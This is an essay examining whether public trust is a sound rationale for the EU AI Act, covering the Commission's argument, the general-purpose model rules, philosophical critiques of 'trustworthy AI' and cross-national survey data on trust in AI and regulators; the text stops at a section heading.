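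In June 2018, the European Commission set up an independent expert group in response to growing ethical questions about AI (Smuha, 2019, *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*). The group presented its ethics guidelines on 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments on a draft. According to the Commission's page *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), AI is trustworthy if it is lawful, ethical and robust.

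"Trustworthy" describes the AI, while "trust" describes the user's attitude, so people can distrust a system that deserves trust or trust one that doesn't. The European Commission linked the two in *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy paper published the same day as the ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI, which were still voluntary. It called ethical AI "a win-win proposition", because respect for people's rights is essential in itself and also "facilitates acceptance by the public". It also said that careless use of AI would make citizens reluctant "to accept or use it".

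Ten months later, the European Commission's *White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020) went further, calling trustworthiness "a prerequisite" for the uptake of AI and lack of trust "a main factor holding back a broader uptake of AI", along with too little investment and too few skills. It now proposed a law to build trust and so "speed up the uptake of the technology". More than 350 organisations had tested the guidelines' checklist, and their feedback showed that existing laws in many sectors didn't specifically cover transparency, traceability or human oversight.

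The Commission called its planned rules an "ecosystem of trust", to go with an "ecosystem of excellence" for research, investment and skills. It expected the rules to give citizens the confidence to use AI and companies the legal certainty to develop it. Some outsiders agreed. GovAI, an AI governance institute, warned in its *Consultation on the European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* that accidents and misuse could undermine the trust the industry needed.

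The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and wrote in its *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) that the proposal aimed to give people "the confidence to embrace AI-based solutions". Agence Europe's *European Commission proposes new rules on artificial intelligence* also reported that the Commission emphasised citizens' trust at the launch. According to the launch announcement, whose wording appears in Engineers Ireland's *Commission proposes new rules and actions for excellence and trust*, the new regulation "will make sure that Europeans can trust what AI has to offer". The Commission's overview page now uses "ensures" instead of "will make sure", although the rules for high-risk systems don't apply yet.

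The proposal's articles contained less of this than the surrounding papers. Article 1, as reproduced in a working document from the Council of the European Union (2021), begins "This Regulation lays down" and lists the contents, with no statement of purpose. Parliament added one to its version in June 2023, and the final text, on the European Commission's *Article 1* page, includes the aim of promoting the uptake of AI. The European Commission's *Recital 176* page includes the same aim among the reasons for acting at EU level instead of leaving the matter to national governments.

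The preamble to the European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) mentions trust, but Article 1, which states the Act's purpose, does not list trust itself as a goal. Recital 6 gives "the need to build trust" as a reason for AI to respect the EU's values, while Recital 2 sets the goal of making the EU a leader in the uptake of trustworthy AI. Whether the Act works depends partly on which of these it is judged by. If a hospital replaces a poor diagnostic tool with a good one, the uptake of trustworthy AI rises even if patients are as suspicious as before.

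### The argument in five premises

The Commission never set out its argument as a list, but its documents contain these premises:

1. People distrust AI, or will come to distrust it if it keeps causing harm.
2. Distrust holds back the uptake of AI.
3. Binding rules make AI more trustworthy.
4. People notice, and trust AI more.
5. More trust leads to more uptake, which brings economic and social benefits.

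The fullest version of the argument is in the European Commission's *Impact Assessment* (2021), the staff analysis published with the proposal. On the first two premises, the staff were a little more cautious than the White Paper. The White Paper said in 2020 that a lack of trust was "holding back" the uptake of AI, while a section heading in the *Impact Assessment* said that mistrust "would slow down" its development. The staff predicted that people would be unlikely to accept AI if they saw it repeatedly endanger safety or infringe rights. They also cited a survey in which 65 per cent of European companies named a lack of trust among citizens as an obstacle to adopting AI.

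Distrust is a particular problem for small companies, which cannot rely on a well-known brand to reassure customers as large companies can. Suppose a start-up sells software that looks for tumours in X-rays. Patients and doctors have never heard of the company, so a hospital may prefer a famous supplier or buy nothing. If the law sets requirements for all such software, the start-up can reassure the hospital by showing that its product meets them.

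The third premise is about binding rules, so the Commission had to explain why voluntary promises weren't enough. Its staff argued that the people affected can't enforce a company's ethical principles, and that no outside authority has the power to check whether the company follows them. Consumers would also have to spend a lot of time working out which promises apply to which product.

The staff considered whether the market would solve the problem by itself as customers learned which companies had a good record. They thought this might happen eventually, after enough incidents, but that people would suffer harm in the meantime and large companies with known brands would benefit most.

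To choose between types of law, the staff compared five options, partly by their likely effect on trust:

| Option | What the EU would do | Expected effect on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Create a voluntary label | More trust in labelled products, but uncertain how many companies would apply |
| 2 | Regulate particular uses one at a time | More trust in those uses, but only after concerns had emerged |
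| 3 | Set binding requirements for all high-risk uses | More trust where people need it most, before AI gets a bad reputation |
| 3+ | Add voluntary codes of conduct for other uses | As option 3, plus more trust wherever companies choose to build it |
| 4 | Set the same binding requirements for all AI | As option 3, with little extra benefit for low-risk uses |

The Commission chose option 3+. Its staff compared the options by reasoning about how people would respond to each type of law. They didn't estimate how many more people would trust AI under option 3 than under option 1.

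The staff had two explanations of how a law would affect people's attitudes, as the fourth premise requires. The first is that people have more trust when they can rely on legal requirements and go to court if necessary. This works only if they know that the requirements exist. The second is that rules prevent scandals that would damage AI's reputation. This could work even if nobody had heard of the AI Act, just as passengers board planes without knowing anything about aviation law. A survey showing that few people know about the Act would therefore count against only the first explanation.

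On the fifth premise, the staff cited two estimates of economic gains by 2030. The consulting firm McKinsey estimated that AI could add about €2.7 trillion, or 20 per cent, to Europe's economic output. The European Parliament's research service estimated that a common EU framework on AI ethics could bring €294.9 billion in additional GDP and 4.6 million jobs. Neither figure measures the value of trust. McKinsey's covers everything Europe might gain from developing and adopting AI. Parliament's is the estimated gain from having a common framework instead of separate national ones, and a large part of it could come from companies dealing with one set of rules, even if public opinion never changed.

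### Reasons that don't depend on trust

Mistrust was one of six problems the Commission's staff listed in making the case for the Act. Two others were risks to safety and to fundamental rights, such as wrongful discrimination. The remaining three were authorities without the powers or expertise to enforce existing law, companies unsure how to comply, and conflicting national measures. The staff attributed mistrust partly to the risks to safety and rights.

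Those risks alone are enough to justify rules. Suppose a bank's AI system wrongly rejects loan applications from people in certain districts, and a required test leads the bank to fix it. The applicants who then get loans benefit whether or not they know about the test, trust the bank's AI or would choose to use it.

Legal certainty is a separate reason for regulating AI, although the Commission often mentioned it alongside trust. Trust is supposed to increase demand by making more people willing to use AI, while legal certainty is supposed to increase supply because developers know what they have to do before they can sell a product. A rise in uptake after the Act could come from either, so uptake figures alone can't show that trust has grown.

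The Act's main legal basis is different again. The EU can legislate only where its treaties allow it, and Article 114 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets it harmonise national laws to make the single market work. The law must genuinely help to remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. A wish to make people trust AI wouldn't be enough. (Some of the Act's limits on police use of biometric AI rest on Article 16, which covers data protection.)

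The Commission had evidence that national rules were coming. By 2020, advisers to the German government had proposed a five-level system of regulation, Denmark had a prototype seal for data ethics, and Malta had introduced voluntary certification. Italy was considering certificates too. If all 27 member states had set their own rules, the X-ray start-up might have needed 27 sets of paperwork to sell one product across the EU. A large company could spread that cost over more sales. The Commission also feared that developers would move to the country with the weakest rules and sell to the rest of the EU from there.

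In the White Paper, the Commission linked fragmentation to trust, warning that national initiatives could "weaken citizens' trust". But a single set of rules helps companies sell across borders whether or not national initiatives weaken trust.

### The rules for models came late, for other reasons

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no chapter on general-purpose models. The five options its staff considered all concerned AI applications, so the staff's analysis of trust and adoption didn't cover the duties that companies such as OpenAI and Mistral now have.

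The governments in the Council took up the question during 2022. In their common position that December, they proposed extending some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI that could end up in high-risk products. They wanted to divide responsibility fairly between companies that build general-purpose AI and companies that use it in products. ChatGPT didn't prompt the proposal, since OpenAI had released it only the week before.

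When a small firm builds a hiring tool on a large company's language model, the Act makes the firm responsible for the tool, including its accuracy and the risk of bias. But the firm didn't choose the model's training data and may not know what it contains. If the model's developer had no duties, the firm would be responsible for decisions it couldn't see or change.

Millions of people were using ChatGPT by the time Parliament adopted its position in June 2023. Parliament wanted developers of what it called foundation models to identify and reduce risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment and democracy. It also pointed to the imbalance of power between these developers and their customers, who have little control over how a model is made.

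In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy resisted binding rules for these models and suggested codes of conduct instead. In December, the negotiators agreed on the binding duties now in the Act. The final preamble gives much the same reasons as the earlier drafts. Recital 101 explains the documentation duties by what downstream companies need to know. Recital 110 lists large-scale dangers, many of which the Code of Practice now names, and neither recital gives public trust as a reason.

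So the trust argument was never the main case for the model rules, and the reasons in Recitals 101 and 110 do not depend on it.

### How trust became attached to the models

Language about trust came to apply to advanced AI models mainly because the Act's general aims apply to every chapter. The Code of Practice repeats Article 1 in the objectives of its safety chapter, which covers risks such as cyberattacks and loss of control, so promoting the uptake of trustworthy AI is one of that chapter's aims. But under the chapter, published by the European Commission, signatories must interpret all its commitments in light of the objective "to assess and mitigate systemic risks". If a developer argued that a lengthy test would slow the uptake of its model, this rule would favour doing the test.

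The European Commission made a broader claim when enforcement began, writing in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that the Act helps ensure that AI is developed and used safely, "giving people and businesses across the EU greater confidence in the technology". It offered no evidence for this in the announcement. In discussing the duties for the most capable models, it returned to risk, mentioning large-scale harm and AI acting outside human control.

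The claim about confidence could still be true of the model rules, though probably not because people read what companies report, since most of it is confidential. The rules are more likely to affect trust by preventing an incident that would turn people against AI. This effect would be hard to prove, because nobody can observe the loss of trust that an avoided incident would have caused.

### The same premise in Washington and London

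Governments that wanted lighter rules have also started from the premise that AI needs public trust. In November 2020 the White House's Office of Management and Budget issued a memo telling US federal agencies how to approach the regulation of AI outside government. According to FedScoop, the first of the memo's ten principles was public trust, which agencies could build through rules that reduce accidents or protect privacy. This is close to the Commission's idea of preventing a bad reputation.

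The White House came to a different conclusion. Agencies were to consider new regulations only after carefully assessing whether existing ones were sufficient, according to Digital Watch's *White House issues Guidance for Regulation of Artificial Intelligence Applications*. They also had to avoid action that would "needlessly hamper AI innovation and growth", as quoted in FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*. The White House memo still allowed narrow rules based on evidence of specific risks.

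The UK government took a similar position to the Commission's in its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*. Increasing public trust was one of the paper's three objectives, along with growth and a leading position for Britain in AI. The government argued that people who don't trust AI will be reluctant to use it, which reduces demand and discourages innovation. But it decided against a new law at first. Instead, it asked existing regulators, such as those for medicines and financial services, to use their current powers to apply five principles, including safety, fairness and transparency.

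All three governments accepted that distrust would hold AI back. They disagreed about the third premise, particularly whether making AI trustworthy requires a new, general law. The Commission's best argument for such a law was that nobody can enforce voluntary principles. That argument is weaker against the British plan than against a company's ethics statement, because existing regulators have some enforcement powers. A medicines regulator, for example, can take a dangerous device off the market. The argument is stronger where no existing regulator has clear responsibility, as with general-purpose models.

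Later American memos used the word "trust" for other purposes. Jones Day's *OMB Directs Agencies to Accelerate AI Adoption and Devise Governance Strategy* describes one from 3 April 2025, which told federal agencies to develop AI strategies, share AI tools and invest in the technology. Its title, reproduced in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust*, links trust with faster adoption. Another memo, summarised in GovWhitePapers' *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles*, requires language models bought by the government to be truth-seeking and ideologically neutral. Officials in Brussels and Washington can therefore mean quite different products when they promise trustworthy AI.

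### Trust and the simplification of the Act

When the European Commission proposed simplifying the Act in November 2025, it gave mostly practical reasons. According to the proposal, it had held a public consultation, collected evidence from companies and set up a panel of small and medium-sized businesses. The Commission wrote in its FAQ that these had revealed "implementation challenges".

The resulting law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, which is hard to reconcile with the argument of 2021. The Commission's staff had recommended binding rules for high-risk uses because that was where people most needed trust, and because having rules from the start would stop a bad reputation from forming. By that reasoning, the delay is harmful, because people will encounter AI in recruitment and lending for more than another year before the rules meant to reassure them apply.

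Legal certainty, the other half of the 2021 argument, supports the delay. Companies don't gain it from requirements whose technical standards aren't ready, and a rule that national authorities can't yet enforce may not reassure anyone either. In 2021, trust and legal certainty had both seemed to be reasons for the same law, but in 2026 they supported different start dates for it.

The date for the rules on general-purpose models did not change, so the Commission gained its powers over the developers of those models well before most of the high-risk rules apply. Yet the Commission had originally cited public trust as a reason for the high-risk rules.

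## Is public trust a good reason to regulate?

The Commission treats greater public trust in AI as a benefit. But trust is only beneficial when the AI deserves it, and much of the academic criticism of "trustworthy AI" starts from that point.

Trust is a person's willingness to rely on something that could harm them, and trustworthiness is the quality of deserving that trust. In her 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?*, the philosopher Onora O'Neill complains that people talk endlessly about trust and rarely connect it with trustworthiness. Trust is much easier to measure, because people who don't deserve trust have to hide the fact. In a 2007 British poll, 90 per cent of respondents generally trusted doctors to tell the truth and 18 per cent trusted journalists, but the poll couldn't measure how honest either group was.

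People misplace both trust and distrust. Investors gave billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, while parents who distrusted the MMR vaccine exposed their children to measles. In a later talk, *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, O'Neill said, "More trust is not an intelligent aim." The aim should be to trust those who deserve it and no one else.

Suppose 60 per cent of people trust each of two medical chatbots, one reliable and the other dangerous. A new law makes both companies publish honest test results. Trust in the reliable chatbot rises to 75 per cent, and trust in the dangerous one drops to 15. Average trust has fallen from 60 per cent to 45, so a survey about medical chatbots in general would probably make the law look like a failure, even though patients are better off.

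Public trust is a respectable reason to regulate if the law helps people trust the right products and avoid the wrong ones. This is harder than just raising trust, because the law has to make AI more trustworthy and also give people some way to tell which products deserve their trust. Raising trust alone is a poor reason to regulate, since a good advertising campaign could do that without making any product safer.

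Asking people for trust is no substitute for giving them evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people may be unable to will themselves to trust without it. *Before and beyond trust*, a paper on medical AI, gives the example of care.data, an English scheme to share patients' records, where asking doubtful people for their trust backfired.

### Does "trustworthy" just mean "acceptable risk"?

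Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt (2023), in *Trustworthy artificial intelligence and the European Union AI act*, accuse the Commission of confusing trustworthiness with the acceptability of risk. They cite the wording of the 2021 proposal, which banned uses with "unacceptable" risks and required the remaining risks of a high-risk system to be "acceptable". Conformity assessments were supposed to ensure that these systems were trustworthy. Developers would do most of the assessing themselves, so in practice "trustworthy" could mean that a company's own experts found the risk acceptable.

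Whether a risk is acceptable is only partly a technical question. If a benefits office uses AI to look for fraud and the system flags one honest claimant in 200, an engineer can measure that rate but has no special authority to decide that it is low enough. People in a district where officials have wrongly accused many residents may distrust the system even if everyone else accepts it. Laux and colleagues think such distrust can be reasonable. They mention a Dutch system for predicting welfare fraud in marginalised neighbourhoods, which stopped operating after widespread criticism.

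They also object that under the proposal, a system was judged before it went on the market, whereas trustworthiness depends on years of checks, communication and accountability.

The best reply is that a law needs some threshold. No aircraft is free of risk, and a regulator who waited for everyone to feel comfortable would never approve one. *How the EU AI Act Seeks to Establish an Epistemic Environment* defends the Act along these lines, arguing that risk categories and certificates stand in for trustworthiness, so people who can't judge a system can leave that judgment to others, whom regulators supervise.

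This is fairly convincing for a medical scanner. It is less convincing for general-purpose models, which get no CE mark and whose developers set their own risk tiers under the Code of Practice. But the complaint about timing is also weaker for these models, because signatories must keep monitoring them after release and normally update their Model Reports every six months. Laux and colleagues wrote about the 2021 proposal and AI in public services, so they didn't consider these rules.

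They credit the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha and her colleagues with an earlier objection, that the proposal left decisions about acceptable risk to companies with money at stake. In a 2021 response to the proposal, Smuha and colleagues set out what "legally trustworthy" AI would need. The law would have to protect fundamental rights, the rule of law and democracy. People would need enforceable rights, authorities would need an effective way to enforce the rules, and the public would need meaningful information and a chance to take part. Smuha and colleagues thought the proposal fell short on all of these.

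The final Act partly satisfied them by letting anyone who suspects a breach complain to a market surveillance authority. But the Commission's complaints channel for general-purpose models is for companies that build on those models, not for their customers.

Some scholars of risk defend leaving such decisions to experts, because lay people and politicians tend to misjudge costs and benefits. They have a point when the question is how much a model would help someone make a biological weapon. But that is a reason to use independent experts, not to let the company selling the model make the final decision.

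### Can anyone trust a machine?

*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) argues for dropping the phrase "trustworthy AI". On this account, if A trusts B to do something, A is confident that B will do it, believes that B is competent, and is vulnerable if B fails. AI can meet all these conditions. But trust also leaves room for betrayal, and it requires A to believe that B cares about A, or that B accepts an obligation to A and can take the blame for breaking it. Ryan argues that narrow AI, which is built for specific tasks, has no feelings and can't bear responsibility. People can rely on it as they rely on a lift, and be disappointed if it breaks down, but it can't betray them.

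Ryan borrows an example from the philosopher Nancy Potter, in which a sexist employer treats female staff well only out of fear of legal sanctions. The women can rely on this employer, but it would be odd to say they trust the employer when they know the motive. The threat of sanctions is also a large part of what the AI Act adds, so if Ryan is right, enforcement can make companies reliable, but people would need some other reason to trust them.

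Ryan's main worry is responsibility. If a fault in a self-driving car's software causes a crash, the manufacturer shouldn't be able to blame the car's decision. *Making Sense of the Conceptual Nonsense 'Trustworthy AI'* (2022) warns that calling AI trustworthy may assign responsibility to things that can't bear it. Ryan would say "reliable AI" and keep the word "trust" for the people and organisations behind it.

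The computer scientist Joanna Bryson also rejects trust in AI, but she doesn't simply propose trusting companies instead. Bryson (2018) writes in *AI & Global Governance* that trust is a relationship between peers, while AI is a set of techniques for building systems. According to her summary in *Posts in 2018*, nobody needs to trust AI if developers build it so that investigators can establish who is at fault. Slides on the National Academies website, which draw on Bryson's work, go further and recommend that citizens demand transparency and accountability from corporations and governments instead of trusting them.

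Other philosophers think a machine can deserve trust. *Beyond the algorithm* explains Kelp and Simion's account, on which being trustworthy means being disposed to fulfil one's obligations. An AI system gets its obligations from its functions, meaning what its designers intended it to do and what it has a record of doing successfully. A system for finding tumours ought to find them, and it deserves trust to the extent that it is disposed to do so, even if it has no goodwill.

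Lawmakers don't need to settle this question. If "trustworthy AI" means AI that works as it should, made by a company that is accountable for it, then Ryan and the Commission could support much the same rules. The Act places duties on providers and other people, not on the AI itself.

Bryson's position is harder to put into practice, because nobody can check everything. According to a lecture text published by the University of Cambridge, even elaborate measures to stop people betraying trust must ultimately rest on trust. Accountability can greatly reduce how much trust people need, but they still have to trust whoever does the checking, such as the investigator who says who was at fault.

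### Who benefits from talk of trust?

The German philosopher Thomas Metzinger served on the expert group that wrote the Commission's 2019 ethics guidelines, and he became one of its harshest critics. In an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*, he called the idea of trustworthy AI "conceptual nonsense" and a marketing story that industry had invented for its future customers.

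Metzinger objected partly to who wrote the guidelines. In slides for a European Parliament event, Metzinger (2019) counted 23 of the 52 experts from companies, 19 from academia and ten from civil society. Only four were philosophers. He and Urs Bergmann, who worked for the online retailer Zalando, initially had the job of defining "red lines", things that nobody in Europe should do with AI. AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines* reports that the guidelines ended up without any, and blames industry for weakening them.

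The group's composition is weaker evidence than it may seem. People from companies were a minority, and Metzinger himself considered the resulting text the best in the world on the subject. Times Higher Education reported that he defined "ethics washing" as organising ethical debates to delay or avoid regulation. If companies had that aim, they failed, because the EU adopted a binding law with a list of banned uses about five years later.

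Metzinger didn't reject the whole approach either. In an interview with Forschung & Lehre (2021), he called the basic European idea exactly right and explained how ethical trustworthiness might set European technology apart from American and Chinese rivals. In the Tagesspiegel Background commentary *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, two ethicists from the expert group also called the emphasis on trustworthiness "ethically laudable", despite the conceptual problems.

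The more serious charge is that adoption has become the goal, which would make distrust merely an obstacle to sales, even when people have good reasons for it. Knowles and Richards (2021), in *The Sanction of Authority*, share this objection and add that most people never decide whether to adopt AI. For example, a job applicant can't choose whether the employer uses AI to sort applications. Public distrust therefore puts little commercial pressure on companies to improve.

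The Act is open to this charge because its first article lists the uptake of AI among its aims, alongside the protection of health, safety and fundamental rights. These aims conflict when a required test shows that a popular product is dangerous. If officials weaken the test so that sales can continue, instead of putting protection first and keeping the product off the market, Metzinger's suspicion looks justified.

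### The case for trusting through institutions

Hardly anyone can inspect a language model, and most people would learn little from trying. Airline passengers don't inspect engines either. They fly because they believe engineers check the aircraft, investigators look into crashes, and someone has the power to ground the fleet. People take medicines for similar reasons.

Knowles and Richards argue that the public can trust AI only by trusting "AI-as-an-institution", their term for the rules that companies work under and the authorities that enforce them, not the companies themselves. This system needs signs that people can interpret, like the white coat that identifies a doctor. A certificate means little if every company interprets it differently. The system also needs norms, and people must see that breaking them has consequences, because a norm loses its legitimacy if offenders go unpunished.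 Finally, the authorities need enough power to act, with checks on that power.

On this view, technical documentation is mainly for auditors. The public needs to know that someone qualified has examined it and can act on it. Knowles and Richards think that explaining a model's inner workings to the public could reduce trust, because it implies that people have to judge the model for themselves. They would like regulators to build a record, similar to case law, of which systems deserved trust and why. They expect trust to grow when the authorities announce that they have found and removed a harmful system, and to fall when someone hides a failure or companies certify themselves.

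Some rules are more likely to affect trust than others. In *Regulating for trust* (2023), Tamò-Larrieux and colleagues expect rules on which tasks AI may perform to have more influence than measures that make people aware of their tendency to rely too much on machines. A limit on tasks is at least easy to understand. The duties for developers of general-purpose models mostly concern testing, security and paperwork, which few people will notice.

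The case for institutional trust is still largely theoretical. Knowles and Richards didn't test their model on people. Richards works for IBM, which sells AI, though industry lobbyists wouldn't usually ask for compulsory outside audits and visible penalties.

More oversight also may not bring more trust. O'Neill points out that Britain and other countries spent two or three decades adding audits, targets and reports while polls generally showed trust declining. These measures evidently didn't prevent the decline, though they may not have caused it. Laux and colleagues cite annual reports to the UK Parliament on animal experiments. The reports were meant to make science more transparent but seem to have increased mistrust of scientists.

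The Carnegie Council's *If “trust is a must,” three practical things that AI regulators need* (2022) argues that regulators have to earn trust too. Laux and colleagues point out that trust in institutions and acceptance of risk tend to go together, but researchers don't know which causes which. If people accept AI's risks because they trust the regulator, the Act can't create acceptance until the Commission has won that trust, but if they trust the regulator because they already like the technology, the Act may have little effect.

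### What would a citizen need to see?

Philosophers disagree about how much evidence people need before they trust someone. Simion and Willard-Kyle argue, roughly, that people may trust someone to do something as long as a norm in force requires it and they have no reason for doubt. By that standard, the Act itself gives Europeans some justification for trusting developers to assess their models, at least until they learn of a breach. O'Neill sets a stricter standard, under which people should have usable evidence of honesty, competence and reliability.

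O'Neill also distinguishes between making institutions behave better and helping outsiders decide whether to trust them. A confidential Model Report can do a good deal to make a developer behave better, because the AI Office may notice a weak argument or a missing test. But it can't help citizens decide whether to trust the developer, because they aren't allowed to read it.

Publishing the whole Model Report wouldn't solve this, because few people could follow it. O'Neill compares overcomplicated accountability to medical consent forms, which patients sign without understanding and which mainly protect the doctor from liability.

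A company's verdict on its own model wouldn't tell people much either. Take 100 models, with invented numbers, of which 80 are adequately safe and 20 are not:

| Who assesses the models | Safe models that pass | Unsafe models that pass | Chance that a model that passed is safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| The developers | 80 of 80 | 18 of 20 | 80 ÷ 98 ≈ 82% |
| Independent evaluators | 76 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 76 ÷ 82 ≈ 93% |

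A person who knew these numbers would give a model an 80 per cent chance of being safe before hearing any verdict. A pass from the developer raises that to only 82 per cent, because the developer passes almost every model. A pass from the independent evaluators raises it to 93 per cent, though they also wrongly fail four safe models. Even a careful report of hundreds of pages gives the public almost no information about whether a model is safe if the company would have reached the same verdict on an unsafe one.

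Citizens therefore mostly need information about the checks. For each leading model, they would need to know whether outsiders tested it, who chose and paid those testers, and how much time and access they had. They would also need to know whether the AI Office had examined the Model Report, what it had asked the company to change, and whether the company had done so. The Office could publish all this without revealing trade secrets or how to get past a safeguard.

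Medicines regulation shows that this is possible. The European Medicines Agency publishes its assessments of medicines, including medicines it turns down, after removing confidential commercial information. Most patients never read these assessments, but doctors, researchers and journalists can, and patients benefit from their scrutiny.

So far, the public can see little of this. The list of signatories, some published summaries and news of the Commission's questions give some reason to think that the authorities are paying attention. But this information doesn't show whether the companies' answers were any good, so it is a weak basis for trusting a particular model.

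### Is a broken rule worse than no rule?

A rule that nobody enforces can do harm, because people may use a product more if they think someone has checked it. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a tool makes ten serious errors in every 1,000 uses, and a new rule would cut that to six. People feel reassured, and use rises from 1,000 to 2,000. If the company follows the rule, there are 12 errors, slightly more than before, but people also get the benefit of twice as many uses. If the company ignores the rule and nobody notices, there are 20 errors. When the failure becomes public, people may also stop using similar tools that are safe.

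The theories also suggest that broken or unenforced rules can damage trust. In Knowles and Richards' model, unpunished offences undermine the norms themselves. For Simion and Willard-Kyle, a known breach can be the kind of reason for doubt that ends people's default entitlement to trust. On Ryan's distinction, people could feel betrayed by a regulator's failure if they had trusted it to protect them, but not if they had expected no protection.

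That doesn't make having no rule better. The same accident could happen without the rule, and then no company would have to report it and no authority could demand changes. A partly enforced rule may still prevent some harm. And if people trusted a regulator that wasn't doing its job, O'Neill's argument implies that they are better off losing that trust, even if polls look worse as a result.

How the failure affects trust depends largely on how it comes to light and what the regulator does next. Knowles and Richards would expect an openly announced penalty or withdrawal to support trust, because people would see the rules working, and a cover-up to undermine it. They don't examine a regulator that failed, so their model can't show how long the damage would last or whether it would be worse than having no rule.

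OpenAI didn't formally report the RubyGems incident. The Commission could say publicly whether it thinks the law required a report, and announce any action it takes. Otherwise, people can't tell whether OpenAI broke a rule, the Commission failed to enforce one, or the rule never covered the incident.

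## What do people say about trusting AI and regulating it?

In an online survey of 48,340 people in 47 countries, 46 per cent were willing to trust AI systems, 66 per cent deliberately used AI at least every few months, and 70 per cent thought AI needed regulation (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025, *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence*). The researchers surveyed just over 1,000 people in each country between November 2024 and mid-January 2025. They ran the study at the University of Melbourne, with funding from the university and from KPMG, an accounting and consulting firm.

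The survey measured trust as people's willingness to rely on an AI system's output, share information about themselves with it, and trust it in general. Forty-six per cent were willing, 35 per cent were unwilling and 19 per cent were neither. Trust was lower in advanced economies (39 per cent) than in emerging ones (57 per cent). More people considered AI accurate and helpful (65 per cent) than considered it safe and ethically sound (52 per cent).

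### Tools, companies, regulators and rules

People can distrust AI tools and still trust the companies that make them or the authorities that regulate them. In *How People Around the World View AI*, the Pew Research Center, a non-partisan American research organisation, measured trust in regulators (Poushter, Fagan and Corichi, 2025). The table combines Pew's figures for France with those from the Melbourne study.

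| Question | Share in France | Answers counted |
|---|---|---|
| Are you willing to trust AI systems? | 33% | At least "somewhat willing" |
| Are you confident that big technology companies will develop and use AI in the public's interest? | 60% | At least "moderate confidence" |
| Do you trust France to regulate AI effectively? | 47% | "Some" or "a lot of" trust |
| Do you trust the EU to regulate AI effectively? | 47% | "Some" or "a lot of" trust |
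| Does AI need regulation? | 71% | At least "somewhat agree" |

Differences in how the researchers counted answers may explain much of why the French appear to trust technology companies far more than the companies' products. The researchers counted the middle answer on the confidence scale, "moderate", as confidence, but did not count the middle answer on the trust scale as trust. Across advanced economies, 64 per cent of respondents had at least moderate confidence in big technology companies, but only 30 per cent had high confidence. The figures for national governments were slightly lower, at 58 and 26 per cent.

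Among Germans, 32 per cent were willing to trust AI tools and 71 per cent saw a need for regulation, almost the same as among the French. But 71 per cent of Germans trusted the EU to regulate AI, compared with 47 per cent of the French.

### Whom do people trust to regulate AI?

Pew interviewed 28,333 adults in 24 countries between 8 January and 26 April 2025, and surveyed Americans separately. It conducted all the interviews in European countries by phone. It asked how much people trusted their own country, the EU, the United States and China "to regulate the use of artificial intelligence effectively". Across countries, a median of 55 per cent trusted their own country, 53 per cent the EU, 37 per cent the US and 27 per cent China.

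The next table lists the nine EU countries that took part. The last column comes from Gillespie and colleagues and gives the average willingness to trust AI on a scale from 1 to 7.

| Country | Trust own country | Trust EU | Trust US | Trust China | Trust in AI (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 70% | 71% | 33% | 23% | 3.5 |
| Netherlands | 68% | 68% | 35% | 25% | 3.6 |
| Spain | 55% | 61% | 34% | 31% | 4.3 |
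| Hungary | 56% | 56% | 56% | 43% | 4.1 |
| Sweden | 55% | 54% | 25% | 15% | 3.7 |
| France | 47% | 47% | 21% | 17% | 3.5 |
| Poland | 53% | 44% | 37% | 13% | 3.8 |
| Italy | 37% | 42% | 32% | 33% | 3.9 |
| Greece | 22% | 38% | 37% | 34% | 4.1 |

The table doesn't support the idea that trust in regulators leads people to trust AI. Germany and the Netherlands, where trust in regulators is relatively high, are near the bottom for trust in AI (the last column), while Greece, where people trust regulators least, is joint second. However, nine countries are too few to prove much, and a pattern between countries needn't hold between individuals.

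Trust in the EU as a regulator also depends on what people think of the EU generally. In Poland, 61 per cent of people with a favourable view of the EU trusted it to regulate AI, compared with 17 per cent of those with an unfavourable view. Many of these people were probably judging the EU without knowing what it had done about AI.

### Support for rules that few people know about

In the Melbourne study, 83 per cent of people didn't know of any law, regulation or government policy that applied to AI in their country. Awareness ranged from 5 per cent in the Czech Republic to 49 per cent in China. People in countries covered by the AI Act were no more aware of rules than people in other advanced economies, and no more likely to think them adequate. The Act had been in force for several months, but its first obligations didn't apply until February 2025, after the survey had ended, so awareness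 may have risen since then.

Even so, 43 per cent of respondents thought that existing laws and safeguards were adequate. Since only 17 per cent knew of any rules, at least 26 per cent (43 minus 17) must have thought this without knowing of any. Their answers probably expressed a general feeling about AI or about the authorities.

Support for regulation is just as unspecific. Gillespie and colleagues asked people who should regulate AI and let them agree with as many options as they liked. International law had the support of 76 per cent, joint regulation by government and industry 71, national government 69, the industry itself 65, and a dedicated independent regulator 64. Supporters of a strict law and supporters of industry self-regulation could both cite majority support from this survey.

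The latest Eurobarometer, the European Commission's regular opinion survey, found even more support. The Commission's *Children's protection online is high priority for 92% of Europeans* (2026) reports that 80 per cent of respondents wanted AI development to be carefully regulated to ensure safety, even if this constrained developers. The survey covered 26,494 people aged 15 and over in all 27 member states, according to MaltaToday's *Malta has EU's highest use of generative AI*. HTN, a health technology news site, reports that they answered in February and March 2026, which was before both the summer's break-ins and the start of enforcement.

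### Polls since the summer

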